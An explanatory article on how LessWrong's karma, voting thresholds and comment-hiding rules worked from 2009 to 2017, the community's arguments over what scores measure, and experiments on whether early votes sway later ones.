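# Karma, voting and the wiki on LessWrong, and their effect on the discussion of AI risk

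## How LessWrong worked when it opened in 2009

LessWrong is a community blog about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, opened it in February 2009. Anyone could register and comment, and readers voted each other's writing up or down. These votes raised or lowered the writer's points total, called karma. The site became one of the main places for argument over AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Many of the people who argued there had no academic standing.

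Whether karma points changed which ideas about AI spread is disputed, and answering that requires knowing what a vote did. The rules changed several times between 2009 and 2017. The fullest surviving description of them is *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009), an introduction for newcomers dated 23 February 2009. It describes a discussion area that opened only in September 2010, so someone revised the text later without changing the date. Any figure in it may therefore date from spring 2009 or from a later year, and other records are needed to determine which.

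### From Overcoming Bias to a site of its own

Yudkowsky had worked on AI before LessWrong. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His mailing list SL4, on superintelligent AI and other far-future technologies, began the same year, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*.

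LessWrong's page on its own history traces the site to Yudkowsky's frustration with correspondents on the mailing list who could not reason in ways he thought obvious. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and failed. He then went largely quiet on the list to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought such research required. He hoped to build a self-sustaining culture that would keep producing researchers while he went back to the research. The community wrote this account years afterwards, and it may make the route from the list to the site look more direct than it was.

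The teaching took place on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic errors in human judgment that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. An early snapshot of the blog lists 21 contributors, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main contributors. The *Overcoming Bias* entry in LessWrong's old wiki gives the common topics as psychology, microeconomics, statistics, probability and, last, "a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then".

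Yudkowsky's essays from 2006 to 2009 are known as the Sequences because he arranged them in series to be read in order. Most are about how to form beliefs and the mistakes people make in doing so. Others are about AI, and he saw the essays on belief as preparation for these. In November and December 2008, he and Hanson also debated at length on the blog whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would far surpass everyone else.

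On 27 January 2009, according to the dates in LessWrong's archive, Yudkowsky told readers of Overcoming Bias that a more open sister site was coming. The plan then was for readers to vote on posts at the new site and for the chief editors to promote those they approved to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as the new site's front page. The editors changed this plan after further talks around the time of the opening. LessWrong got its own front page and Yudkowsky's old essays as its initial content, while Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

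LessWrong's software was adapted from the published source code of Reddit, a site where users share links and vote them up or down. Wesley Moore, a programmer who joined the firm Tricycle Developments (later Trike Apps) in January 2009, spent his first weeks there turning the code into a blogging platform. In *My First New Site is Live*, Moore described the work as his first Python project and said the launch had gone well, apart from a user with a questionable name who posted off-topic material. The code stayed open to outside programmers, and LessWrong's public repository describes it as a fork of Reddit's code, meaning a copy that is developed separately.

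The site opened for testing on 26 February. Only administrators could post, but everyone else could register, comment and vote. LessWrong's archive shows 414 comments under an early invitation to readers to tell how they became rationalists. Yudkowsky also opened a thread called *Issues, Bugs, and Requested Features*, which eventually received 674 comments. One user there, discouraged that his suggestion had received only downvotes, was delighted to find that his karma was 4,294,967,293. The software could not display negative totals, so −3 wrapped around to 2³² − 3.

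### Votes, scores and karma

Each post and comment had two links, "Vote up" and "Vote down". Its score was its upvotes minus its downvotes. An author's karma was the running total of points from votes on everything he or she had written. For the first ten months, each vote changed both the item's score and the author's karma by one point. Everyone's vote counted equally. Votes from high-karma users counted for more only on the rebuilt site, years later.

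Karma first gave users a privilege on 5 March 2009, when *Posting now enabled* (Yudkowsky, 2009) opened posting to anyone with at least 20 points. Administrators could also grant posting rights by hand, though Yudkowsky expected this to be rare. When users immediately asked what counted as on topic, he left much of the decision to voters. "Let the market decide; but you are the market", he wrote, and he asked them to demand more enlightenment from a post the further it strayed from rationality. He was stricter about AI, the Singularity Institute's favorite subject, and a ban kept it off the site at first. Overcoming Bias had screened posts in advance, whereas on LessWrong a bad post could appear, and readers could then vote it down or editors could decline to promote it.

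The threshold affected how people voted as well as who could post. Kaj Sotala, an early user, said he had upvoted comments quite loosely until points began to matter, and that after 5 March he passed over comments he would earlier have upvoted.

The twenty-point threshold was easier to reach than it looked, because the software automatically upvoted each new comment on its author's behalf. That vote counted towards karma, so a person could qualify with twenty comments that no other reader had upvoted. Yudkowsky knew about the flaw and gave it a low priority. One user with 19 points wondered in a comment whether posting it would bring him to twenty, and what would happen if readers thought he was trying to game the system.

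The fix came on 8 April, when Yudkowsky (2009) announced in *Zero-based karma coming through* that new posts and comments would start at zero and that authors could no longer vote for themselves. Moore explained in the comments that the software stored users' karma totals separately from the votes behind them, so correcting the earlier totals would need special code, and he doubted it was worth the trouble. Early users therefore kept a free point for each comment from the site's first six weeks. One of them suggested that early adopters perhaps deserved a bonus. Another complained that a few people with poor comments had high karma only because they commented often.

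Moore used the same thread to report a limit on downvotes. At first, users could cast only as many downvotes as they had karma points. Some people reached the limit unexpectedly, and Moore raised it to four times karma, where it stayed. He intended the limit to stop people from registering new accounts and downvoting everything. Upvotes had no limit. The limit applied to a user's total downvotes, not to downvotes per day, so someone who reached it could withdraw an old downvote to cast a new one.

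Several users saw problems with this. Readers who never wrote anything could no longer downvote comments, and one person worried that the rule implied their opinions did not matter. Another, posting as thomblake, pointed out that a spammer could open several accounts, have them upvote each other without limit, and use the resulting karma to downvote others. He had also considered giving more weight to votes from people with high karma, but had not proposed it, partly because he feared an echo chamber and partly because his own karma was high.

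The rules did not define what a vote expressed. Early on, a contributor to the *Issues* thread complained that people voted for comments they agreed with, warned that this would drive away visitors with other opinions, and asked for separate votes on quality and agreement. The old software kept a single pair of voting links throughout, so a low score might mean that a comment was careless or only that readers disagreed with it. This ambiguity mattered on a site where people argued about contested forecasts of AI.

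### What readers saw

Comments on LessWrong were threaded, so each reply appeared beneath the comment it answered, and every comment had its own score. Overcoming Bias had offered neither threads nor votes. Readers could sort comments by popularity, controversy or age. Threading suited long exchanges between two people, because their replies stayed together however many others were commenting. It also made new comments harder to follow, because they could appear anywhere in the tree, and some of the first users asked for a flat list as well.

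The software collapsed comments with low scores, hiding them from most readers, although anyone who logged in could choose a different threshold. In April 2009 the default setting hid comments below −4, as Moore confirmed to a user who asked. The revised About page gives the threshold as −3 or lower, so the default changed some time after that April. Yudkowsky warned people not to write long, thoughtful answers to trolls, because most readers would never see them. The same applied to a good answer beneath an honest but unpopular comment. Under the later default, three readers could hide such a comment by voting it down, provided nobody voted it up.

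A post with a poor score disappeared from the "What's New" list but remained under "Recent Posts", which confused people. The software was also meant to hide a new post's score for a while, but a user pointed out that the sidebar still displayed it.

Editors chose which posts to promote to the front page. The About page listed their criteria as substantive new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance, so a high score could help a post but did not guarantee it a place. Posts that only linked to something elsewhere had to be exceptionally good. Yudkowsky meant the promoted posts as a filtered stream for casual or busy readers, so the editors had the most influence over people who rarely visited. Regular readers could instead follow the newest posts, the top-scoring posts or the comments.

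A column on the right of the page listed the ten contributors with the most karma, which gave them another kind of visibility. One user asked for a list of a hundred, reasoning that more people would write if they could see themselves on it.

LessWrong also had a separate wiki, which recorded the community's terms and dates from 12 March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki. Its contents moved from Wikia, an outside host, to LessWrong's own wiki. User accounts did not, so contributors had to register again.

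### Ten points for a post

For most of 2009, an upvote earned the author one point of karma, whether it was on a long post or a one-line comment. The best way to gain karma was therefore to write many comments and no posts, and at least one user said that this did not feel right. Others had mentioned that karma was part of their reason for writing. According to the *Issues* thread, this led to a change in the incentives. Each upvote on a post now earned its author ten points and each downvote took away ten, while an upvote on a comment still earned one.

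The multiplier took effect on 22 December 2009, the date the archive of LessWrong (2009) gives for Yudkowsky's announcement, "Karma Changes". One objection was that posts already collected more votes than comments, because more people read them, and that a factor of two or three would have been enough. Other users disliked the lack of discussion beforehand.

In 2009, people put passing thoughts and half-formed ideas in open threads, which were regular posts made to hold comments on any subject. The December 2009 thread drew 275 comments. A separate discussion area took over this role the next year, and the user Emile announced it on 28 September 2010 in *New Discussion section on LessWrong* (LessWrong, 2010). It was for topics "not yet ready or not suitable" for the main site. Posting there required 2 points, compared with 20 for the main site, and a vote on a discussion post was worth one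 point to the author. When someone asked about the open threads, another user saw no good reason to continue them.

Under these rules, a post with 30 upvotes and 5 downvotes has a score of 25 wherever it appears. On the main site, its author gains 30 × 10 − 5 × 10 = 250 points of karma. In the discussion area, the author gains 30 − 5 = 25, the same as for a main-site post from before 22 December 2009.

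An author with 250 points could post in both places and cast up to 1,000 downvotes, four for each point. An author with 25 points could also post in both places, since that required only 20 points, but could cast only 100 downvotes. One well-received discussion post was therefore enough to earn the right to post, and the tenfold vote helped an established writer mostly by raising their standing in the public list and giving them many more downvotes. Each downvote on a main-site post took 10 points from its author, so 1,000 of them would take 10,000 points from other authors. To earn the same 250 points from comments, the writer would have needed 250 more upvotes than downvotes.

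Authors could also lose more karma on the main site. A post with 5 upvotes and 8 downvotes lost its author 30 points there, more than the total needed to post on the main site, but only 3 in the discussion area. Writers therefore had a reason to choose the main site when they expected a warm reception and to keep odd or unfinished arguments, on AI or anything else, in the discussion area.

The cap on downvotes kept new accounts from misusing them, as Moore intended, but it did little to stop an established user with a grudge and plenty of karma. Moderators banned one user in July 2014 for using mass downvotes to harass others, and another in December 2015 for downvoting in retaliation. On 1 December 2016 the site disabled downvoting. Timelines Wiki records this as a temporary measure, but the old software was by then near the end of its use. The open beta of a rebuilt LessWrong began on 20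 September 2017, and the new version replaced the old one in March 2018.

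## Arguments about what a karma score measures

Defenders of LessWrong's voting system believed that a score measured the quality of a piece of writing. Their case had four premises: readers can recognise good writing; voting takes so little effort that many readers will do it; everyone can see the scores, so writers learn what the community values; and people vote on the text regardless of the author's status, so an unknown person with a good argument can score well. If all four are true, a forum can sort thousands of comments on a hard subject without an editor reading every one. Users of the site disputed each premise, and many of their objections date from the spring of 2009.

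### Readers as judges

In *Positivist's guide to voting*, a thread from early April 2009, a user called gjm reported a reasonable correlation between the scores of comments and their quality. gjm was less sure about karma, because it rewarded people for writing a lot at least as much as for writing well. A later post, *Proposal*, said LessWrong's scores reflected the merits of an argument more objectively than scores on other sites did. Both users relied only on their own opinions of quality. Regular users probably shared the voters' tastes, so they would have found the scores sensible whether or not an outsider did.

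One newcomer doubted the scores because points seemed too easy to earn. In a comment on *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, an essay Yudkowsky published on 21 April 2009, this user confessed to being "a complete poser" who had gained more than 50 points by finding flaws in other people's comments, while barely knowing the site's terms. The user worried that any fool could get by with basic logic and the right key terms in the right order. The user may have been too modest, since finding a flaw in an argument is useful and does not require the jargon.

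The worry about competence is more serious where a subject needs specialist knowledge. *Improving on the Karma System* (2021), a post on the rebuilt site, compares giving everyone an equal vote to making the investor Peter Thiel run a fund jointly with eight random people. *Eigenkarma*, a post on a related forum for effective altruists, adds that the problem grows with the community, because people like to join groups whose members are more skilled than they are. As a result, the skill of the median voter falls, and simpler material drives out complex thinking.

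Users argued under Yudkowsky's essay about whether readers who are out of their depth should abstain from voting. One thought that downvotes from confused readers would pull the discussion down to the level of the least competent. Another answered that a good comment would still get a positive score if most people understood it, and that if most people did not, the writer should have explained it better. This is a fair standard for everyday argument, but a technical point about AI can be correct and clearly explained and still be too hard for most readers to follow. A scrupulous voter also pointed out that if careful people abstain, hasty ones decide the score.

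Both later posts propose giving some people's votes more influence. *Improving on the Karma System* proposes that users rate posts out of five stars, with a user's ratings counting for more the better they match those of moderators, who would review a sample of posts. *Eigenkarma* would let each reader decide whose upvotes to see. The star scheme helps only if the moderators are better judges than the crowd. Personal filters avoid relying on moderators, but readers would see different scores for the same post, and a score could no longer show a writer what the community as a whole thought.

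### The effort of voting

*Improving on the Karma System* gives two reasons for keeping votes. They let a reader who has no time to write a five-page rebuttal downvote a sloppy argument, and they spare everyone a stream of comments that only express approval. It also objects that, because voting takes so little effort, someone who skims and votes on everything can cast many times more votes than someone who thinks each point through. Writing with immediate appeal therefore gathers votes quickly, while a subtle argument depends on readers who rarely vote.

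Voting habits differed widely. An *Essay-Question Poll* in spring 2009 asked users twelve questions about how they voted. One respondent guessed that they voted on 1 to 5% of comments. Another used to vote down a little over a third of the comments they read and vote up about a tenth, until they ran out of downvotes. But this second respondent also tried to read every comment, so casting many votes does not prove haste. The respondents were few and self-selected, so their answers do not establish which kind of voter was typical.

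### Yudkowsky's defence of the downvote

Writers can learn from scores only if readers are willing to give low ones, and Yudkowsky thought LessWrong's readers were too reluctant to do so. That spring he complained that they treated −1 as terrible and −4 as hardly imaginable. *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* argued that this reluctance was dangerous.

The essay describes how a good online community decays. Good conversation attracts able people, and then a fool joins. The discussion gets a little worse, or much worse if the fool posts often and is just articulate enough that others feel obliged to correct him. The community then attracts weaker newcomers. A second fool arrives, the two start talking to each other, and the members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave. No single step seems bad enough to justify banning anyone, so moderators wait too long. Yudkowsky said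 he had seen this happen to communities of rationalists, though he named none. He thought academics underestimated the danger because high fees and the fear of bad grades protected their discussions.

Ordinary readers on LessWrong could push bad comments out of sight by downvoting them, and Yudkowsky urged them to trust their judgment in doing so. He described a reader who wants to downvote a comment that seems poor but hesitates, worried that they merely dislike its conclusion or its author. He bet that the comment really is poor at least nine times out of ten. He concluded, "You have the downvote. Use it or USENET", referring to the internet's early, open discussion groups.

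He gave no data for the figure, and even if it is right, groupthink could still be a problem. Suppose that readers hesitate over 100 comments, ten of which are good comments defending an unpopular view. If readers misjudge only those ten, they are right nine times out of ten but wrong about every comment defending the unpopular view. Mistakes could easily cluster this way, because people are quicker to find flaws in an argument when they reject its conclusion.

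Because of the essay, one reader resolved to start downvoting despite being very unsure of their own judgment. Another said soon afterwards that the new enthusiasm for downvotes had made them drop a comment they were about to post, and that they would never know whether anyone would have gained from it.

A score also didn't explain why people had voted as they did. The self-described poser had comments with scores from −2 to 5 and could not tell whether tone, wisdom or usefulness explained the difference. When the user asked why a comment had lost points, its score went back up, which added to the confusion. gjm suggested letting voters attach a short anonymous explanation that readers could see by hovering over the score. Others thought this was too much work for people who were already doing the site a service by voting. Better feedback might also have encouraged people to write for karma,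 since rhetoric can win votes without improving an argument. One user admitted they would be tempted to do this if they learned which features of their writing went with high karma.

### What a vote was supposed to mean

These lessons also depended on voters meaning roughly the same thing by a vote. In *Positivist's guide to voting*, a user called CannibalSmith proposed upvoting what you want to see at the top of the page and downvoting what you don't. A respondent pointed out that few comments belong at the top, so if everyone followed this rule, most readers would downvote most comments. If 20 readers wanted a comment at the top and 30 did not, its score would be −10, and the software would hide it even though two in five readers thought it outstanding.

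Many people voted with a target score in mind. Users in the thread distinguished "hard" votes, which push a score as far as possible in one direction, from "soft" votes, which only bring a comment back towards neutral when its score looks wrong. One respondent to the *Essay-Question Poll* sometimes downvoted comments they would have upvoted from zero, because the score had climbed too high. Another thought this practice extremely harmful and wanted voters to ignore the current score. The choice affects how to interpret a score. If 20 people like a comment, it scores 20 when they all vote without regard to the current score, but only 3 when they all think it deserves a 3 and stop voting there.

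People also upvoted comments for different reasons, which a single score did not distinguish. A comment might be well argued, funny or important, or it might state what the reader already believed. The user who had asked for separate votes on quality and agreement in *Issues, Bugs, and Requested Features* thought they would help voters as well as writers, because voters would sometimes learn that others found a comment they agreed with poorly argued. A participant in *Positivist's guide to voting* called the suggestion brilliant but said the programmers had more urgent work.

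A reasonable objection to having separate votes for agreement and quality was that the two would often match. One respondent to the *Essay-Question Poll* often opened the comments intending to make an argument, found that someone else had already made it, and upvoted that comment, both because they agreed and because they believed it added something important. Separate votes would still be useful when they differed, especially for a good defence of an unpopular view. LessWrong introduced an agreement vote in 2022, thirteen years after users first asked for one.

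Subtracting downvotes from upvotes also lost information. gjm noted that a comment with 1 upvote and no downvotes had the same score as one with 14 upvotes and 13 downvotes. A new user commenting on Yudkowsky's essay could not tell whether their one-point comments were controversial, slightly above average or dull. *Proposal* asked the site to show upvotes and downvotes separately, which would have solved this problem. The star ratings in *Improving on the Karma System* would not have solved it, as the post concedes.

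### Unknown writers and the size of the audience

Voters could see the author's name beside each comment, though they did not need to know it to vote. In the *Essay-Question Poll*, one respondent called the author important context for understanding a comment. Another reported being less inclined to upvote the top contributors because everyone expected brilliance from them. Some readers installed an add-on called the anti-kibitzer, which hid names and scores, so at least a few suspected that seeing these affected their judgment.

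An unknown writer could rise without a degree, but only if people read what they wrote. Suppose that a tenth of readers upvote a comment and one in fifty downvotes it. The comment scores 4 with 50 readers and 40 with 500, even though readers' opinion of it is the same. Comments on old posts were at a disadvantage because few people were still reading. For posts, a user in *Positivist's guide to voting* observed that much depended on whether Yudkowsky promoted them to the front page.

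Growth makes old and new scores hard to compare for the same reason. *Improving on the Karma System* gives the example of Joe Biden, who received more votes in 2020 than any American politician before him, largely because more people voted. Participants in the 2009 thread discussed showing the ratio of upvotes to downvotes, which would remove most of the effect of audience size. But a ratio would make a comment with a single upvote look better than one with 90 upvotes and 10 downvotes.

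### A model of the writer's decision

Votes can also affect what people write. In a simple model, a writer posts a comment when the expected total benefit from upvotes exceeds the expected total harm from downvotes. Suppose a downvote hurts the writer twice as much as an upvote pleases them, so each upvote has a benefit of 1 and each downvote a harm of 2.

| Comment | Expected upvotes | Expected downvotes | Score | Value to the writer |
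|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Dissenting | 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 × 1 − 5 × 2 = −2 |

Both comments would end with a score of 3 and earn the same karma. The writer posts the safe one and withholds the dissenting one, although twice as many readers would have upvoted it. On these values, a comment is worth posting only if more than two-thirds of its votes are upvotes. Comments with between a half and two-thirds upvotes would have earned a positive score, but nobody writes them. A bigger audience makes this worse. If both comments got twice as many upvotes and downvotes, the safe one would be worth 4 to its writer and the dissenting one −4.

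The two-to-one ratio is an assumption, though a plausible one for a new user. One person pointed out in 2009 that a lone −1 looks like the whole community's judgment when it may come from a single reader. Another user claimed to write exactly as if nobody were voting, and for such a person votes carry almost no reward or penalty. The model therefore implies that some dissenters will remain, and that they will tend to be people who do not mind disapproval. This may make dissent on the site look more combative than it otherwise would.

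Abolishing the downvote would make the dissenting comment worth more to its writer than the safe one, 8 against 4, but it would also protect comments that almost everyone wishes were not there. Suppose a weak joke would get 3 upvotes and 6 downvotes. With downvotes it is worth 3 − 12 = −9, so the writer doesn't post it. Without them it is worth 3 for a minute's work, while a researched post might take days to earn 20, so writers who care about votes would learn to produce jokes.

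Without downvotes, readers would also lose a way to hide spam and abuse, and a low score could mean either that a comment was bad or that few people had seen it. A user who proposed an upvote-only system in *Positivist's guide to voting* acknowledged that this ambiguity would affect late comments, and thought the threshold for posting would have to rise from 20 points to 100 or 200. In later debates, supporters said people could still criticise a bad comment in a reply, which would tell the author what was wrong. But replies take time, and they give a persistent bad commenter the attention Yudkowsky had warned about. Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, compromised by letting only users with at least 500 points downvote.

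### What the arguments predict

If visible scores sway readers, an early upvote should raise a comment's final score regardless of its content. *Improving on the Karma System* predicted this herding on LessWrong, though with some doubt because the site had so many contrarians. Soft voting should have the opposite effect, since readers would vote an inflated score back down. Giving some comments an early vote at random could show which effect is stronger.

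Quick, easy votes should favour comments that are fluent, immediately appealing and full of terms that regular readers know. Such comments would then tend to score higher than others of equal quality. Testing this properly requires a judgment of quality that does not come from the same voters.

High scores bring more readers, and more readers bring more votes, so attention and points should become concentrated on a few posts and authors. The same pattern could arise without this feedback if very good writers are rare, so the order of events is more useful than the final totals for telling the two explanations apart.

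If voters respond mainly to the text, people without academic jobs should be able to earn high karma, and having a degree should add little to a comment's score. If voters instead favor names they recognize, early members should keep an advantage over newcomers who write equally well.

The final prediction is that comments against the majority view will score lower than equally good comments in favour of it, and that the people who write them will post less over time. This is the hardest prediction to check, because there is no record of the comments people decided not to post. Popular criticism on the site is only partial evidence against it, since readers may have upvoted the kinds of criticism they were already sympathetic to.

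## Experiments on whether early votes sway later ones

Herding can happen in several ways. A reader who is unsure about a post may take its score as evidence that it is good. A score may also prompt people to vote who otherwise wouldn't. On sites that sort by score, an early upvote moves a post up the page, where more people read it. Researchers cannot detect these effects from a high final score alone, because a good post attracts both early and late upvotes. To separate influence from quality, they have to upvote or downvote randomly chosen posts and compare the final scores. One person tried this with 17 posts on LessWrong, and researchers have done it with tens of thousands on larger sites.

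### Gwern's coin flips

On 27 February 2012, the user Grognor remarked in an online chat that many of LessWrong's highest-scoring posts had a first comment that opened with "upvoted". A post Grognor admired had only 23 points, and its first comment said "not upvoted". Grognor thought the "upvoted" comments attracted votes. Another user, Boxo, replied that if many people want to upvote a post, some of them will say so. Kaj Sotala admitted that he sometimes wanted to upvote things because others had, though he usually decided before reading the comments.

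Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who took part in the chat, began a test the same day. According to his *LW anchoring experiment*, he registered a second account, Rhwawn, and posted some ordinary comments from it to make it look genuine. Whenever he published a post, he flipped a coin. On heads he used Rhwawn to comment "Upvoted", and on tails "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason such as "very interesting" or "not very interesting". He never used the account to vote on the post. He recorded the post's score a month later. He also invited eight other frequent posters to flip coins for their own posts and share the account.

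Gwern used stock reasons as a compromise between bare "Upvoted" comments, which he had seen drop out of view, and detailed comments. He thought the quality of detailed comments would vary with how well he knew the subject, making them hard to compare.

The authors knew about the experiment, but the readers did not. Gwern argued that the deception was harmless because the coin gave authors an expected gain of zero and readers encounter many other nudges. The expected gain is zero only if praise and criticism have equal and opposite effects, and nobody knew beforehand whether they did.

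He published the scores of all 17 posts:

| Rhwawn's comment | Scores after a month | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Downvoted" (9 posts) | 9, 11, 11, 16, 19, 20, 23, 33, 45 | 20.8 | 19 |
| "Upvoted" (8 posts) | 10, 19, 20, 22, 49, 50, 62, 120 | 44.0 | 35.5 |
| "Upvoted", without the top post | 10, 19, 20, 22, 49, 50, 62 | 33.1 | 22 |

Scott Alexander, one of the site's most popular writers, wrote the post with 120 points under the pseudonym Yvain. Without that post, the gap between the means shrinks from 23 points to 12, and the gap between the medians shrinks to 3.

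Because one popular post can distort an average this much, Gwern used the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores. It compares every post in one group with every post in the other (9 × 8 = 72 pairs). The post with the negative comment scored higher in 19 pairs and the post with the positive comment in 53, counting a tie as half. If the comments had no effect, the expected split would be 36 to 36. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time (p = 0.11). Leaving out Yvain's post removes nine pairs, in all of which the post with the positive comment scored higher, and raises the p-value to 0.20.

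Gwern also fitted a Poisson model, which gave a p-value below one in a trillion. This result deserves no weight, because the model assumes that the variance of the scores in each group roughly equals their mean, and in the "Downvoted" group the variance is 137 and the mean is 20.8. Scores differ far more between popular and neglected posts than the model assumes, so ordinary variation appears as an effect of the comments.

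The experiment was supposed to last a year, but by September 2012 Gwern had lost interest and found it a chore to keep writing the genuine comments that disguised Rhwawn. Stopping out of boredom is less harmful than stopping when the results look good, but it left him with very little data. If a positive comment raised scores by 25%, or about 5 points on an average of 21, he would have needed roughly 80 posts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, even if scores varied only as much as they did in the "Downvoted" group.

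Gwern still regarded the p-values as evidence of an effect, since with so few posts only an enormous effect could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The small sample is a good reason not to conclude that the comments did nothing, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for an effect. Every post also received either praise or criticism, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether praise raised scores or criticism lowered them. Gwern doubted that a difference of ten points would have important consequences, such as driving away someone who should have stayed.

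Readers' votes on Rhwawn's comments gave a clearer result. Gwern estimated that the negative comments averaged −6.4 points and the positive ones −0.3, with a 95% range of about 2 to 10 points for the difference. Gwern concluded that LessWrong was hostile to poorly argued criticism but tolerated empty praise.

This bears on whether readers treated dissent more harshly than agreement, because "rather obvious" and "not at all obvious" are equally unsupported, yet they punished only the criticism. But someone can dislike a post without rejecting the community's views, and some readers may simply think that a downvote needs more explanation than an upvote. The low scores also weakened the experiment, because the software hid low-scoring comments and many readers probably never saw the criticism meant to influence them.

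### False votes on a news site

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, manipulated comment scores for five months on a news site similar to Reddit. They could not name the site for legal reasons. According to MIT News, the trial covered 101,281 comments. Some started with a false upvote, some with a false downvote, and the rest with neither. The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than an untreated comment, and the final scores of falsely upvoted comments were 25% higher on average.

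False downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted further downvotes, but even more upvotes from readers who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly. The net effect was slightly positive and not statistically significant, according to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review of research on online culture.

The false votes might have changed people's opinions or merely brought in different voters. The researchers could check because they observed the same users voting on many comments. Taylor reports in a summary on his website, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that the false votes prompted more people to vote, but that he and his colleagues found little sign that they attracted a different type of voter. The share of upvotes also changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

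Herding also depended on the topic. It occurred in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, information technology, general news or the site's "fun" category. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether the difference depended on how subjective or emotional a topic was. The trial could not show whether it did, and LessWrong's mixture of technical argument and personal philosophy does not fit neatly into either group. Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, wondered whether the bias towards positive votes was peculiar to the site used in the trial.

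### Random votes on Reddit

A trial on Reddit soon produced a different pattern. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, used a program that picked the newest post every two minutes between September 2013 and January 2014 and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. They collected the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes. Across 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the average final score by 11% and a downvote lowered it by 5%. Collins, in *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, reports that upvoted posts averaged a little over 32 points, so one random upvote led to about three more points.

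Most posts gained nothing from the extra upvote, however. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier paper on the same trial, reported that the median score was 2 with or without the upvote, while a downvote reduced it to 1. A few very successful posts raised the average. Upvoted posts were 24.6% more likely than untreated ones to reach 2,000 points.

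For comments, the results were almost the reverse of those on the news site. Among 96,486 Reddit comments, a random downvote cut the average final score by 37%. An upvote did not significantly raise the average, though tests based on the order of the scores detected a shift.

Glenski and Weninger attribute the differences mainly to visibility. Reddit ranked posts by score, so an upvote brought a post more readers, and most votes on Reddit were upvotes. Reddit showed only 200 comments by default in long threads, so a single early downvote could push a comment out of view. The news site ordered comments by time, so a downvoted comment stayed in place, where readers could still see it and upvote it. This explanation fits both sets of results, but Glenski and Weninger could not test it because they had not recorded where each comment appeared on the page.

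### How a small lead grows

Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, studied the effect of list position alone. They paid people online to look through a list of science stories and vote for the interesting ones. A story at the top received about five times as much attention as one lower down.

That ratio can turn a one-point lead into a large one. Suppose two posts are equally good, and one in ten readers upvotes each. Post A gets the first upvote and takes the top position. Of every 100 visitors, 50 read the top post and 10 read the lower one, so A gains 5 points and B gains 1. If the site showed the posts in random order, each would get 30 readers per 100 visitors and gain 3 points.

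| Visitors | Sorted by score: A | Sorted by score: B | Random order: A | Random order: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 500 | 26 | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 10 | 31 | 30 |

Readers in this example ignore the scores, so position alone increases A's lead from 1 point to 41. To start catching up, B would have to be more than five times as appealing to its readers as A is to its own. In Lerman and Hogg's experiment, the most appealing stories were only about four times as appealing as the least appealing ones.

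When Lerman and Hogg sorted their list by popularity, the order almost stopped changing after about 50 people had voted. They ran this version twice with different people, and different stories ended up at the top. Sorting by popularity still put more of the appealing stories near the top than a random order did. Most sites move older posts down the page, which stops a lead from growing indefinitely.

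### Can later voters undo the damage?

Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, showed mathematically that an early error in a rating may persist however many people vote. In their model, each person sees the current average rating and gives a rating somewhere between that average and their own opinion. But if people who like the item and people who dislike it defer to the average equally, the rating ends up where independent judgments would have put it.

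The result changes if critics are less sure of themselves. Suppose half the raters think an item deserves 1.0 and half think it deserves 0.4, so the true average is 0.7. The admirers give the displayed average a weight of 0.2, and the critics give it a weight of 0.6. The average x then settles where

x = ½(0.2x + 0.8 × 1.0) + ½(0.6x + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.4x + 0.48,

which gives x = 0.8. More raters do not bring it back to 0.7. If people defer more the further the average is from their own opinion, a divided audience can even have two stable averages, and the first few raters may decide which one it reaches.

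The model describes average ratings, whereas LessWrong displayed a net total. But a reader would inflate that total in a similar way if they disliked a post, saw that it had 50 points, and didn't downvote it for fear of having missed something.

### Newer trials

Recent experiments provide more evidence that a post's position affects readers than that its vote count does. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Chan, Saha and colleagues showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, with the same posts in different positions. When a post moved from the top to between sixth and tenth place, the odds that people would choose to read it fell by about 40%, though few participants thought position had influenced them. Showing or hiding the vote counts made no significant difference. All these posts were already popular, so the experiment does not show how readers react to a new post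 with a score of 1 or −1.

*Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation. In 2022 the researchers upvoted new questions at random on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and analysed 22,856 questions. An extra upvote brought a question about 12 more views, beyond the average of 75, and made it more likely to get an answer. It did not lead to further upvotes. This is the strongest recent evidence against herding, but the average untreated question gained only 0.07 points in four weeks, so there was very little voting to influence.

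Within four weeks, the upvote did make the people who had asked the questions 6.3% more likely to ask another and 12.9% more likely to answer someone else's. If writers on LessWrong reacted similarly, a lucky first upvote could have influenced who kept writing there even if it had no effect on later voters.

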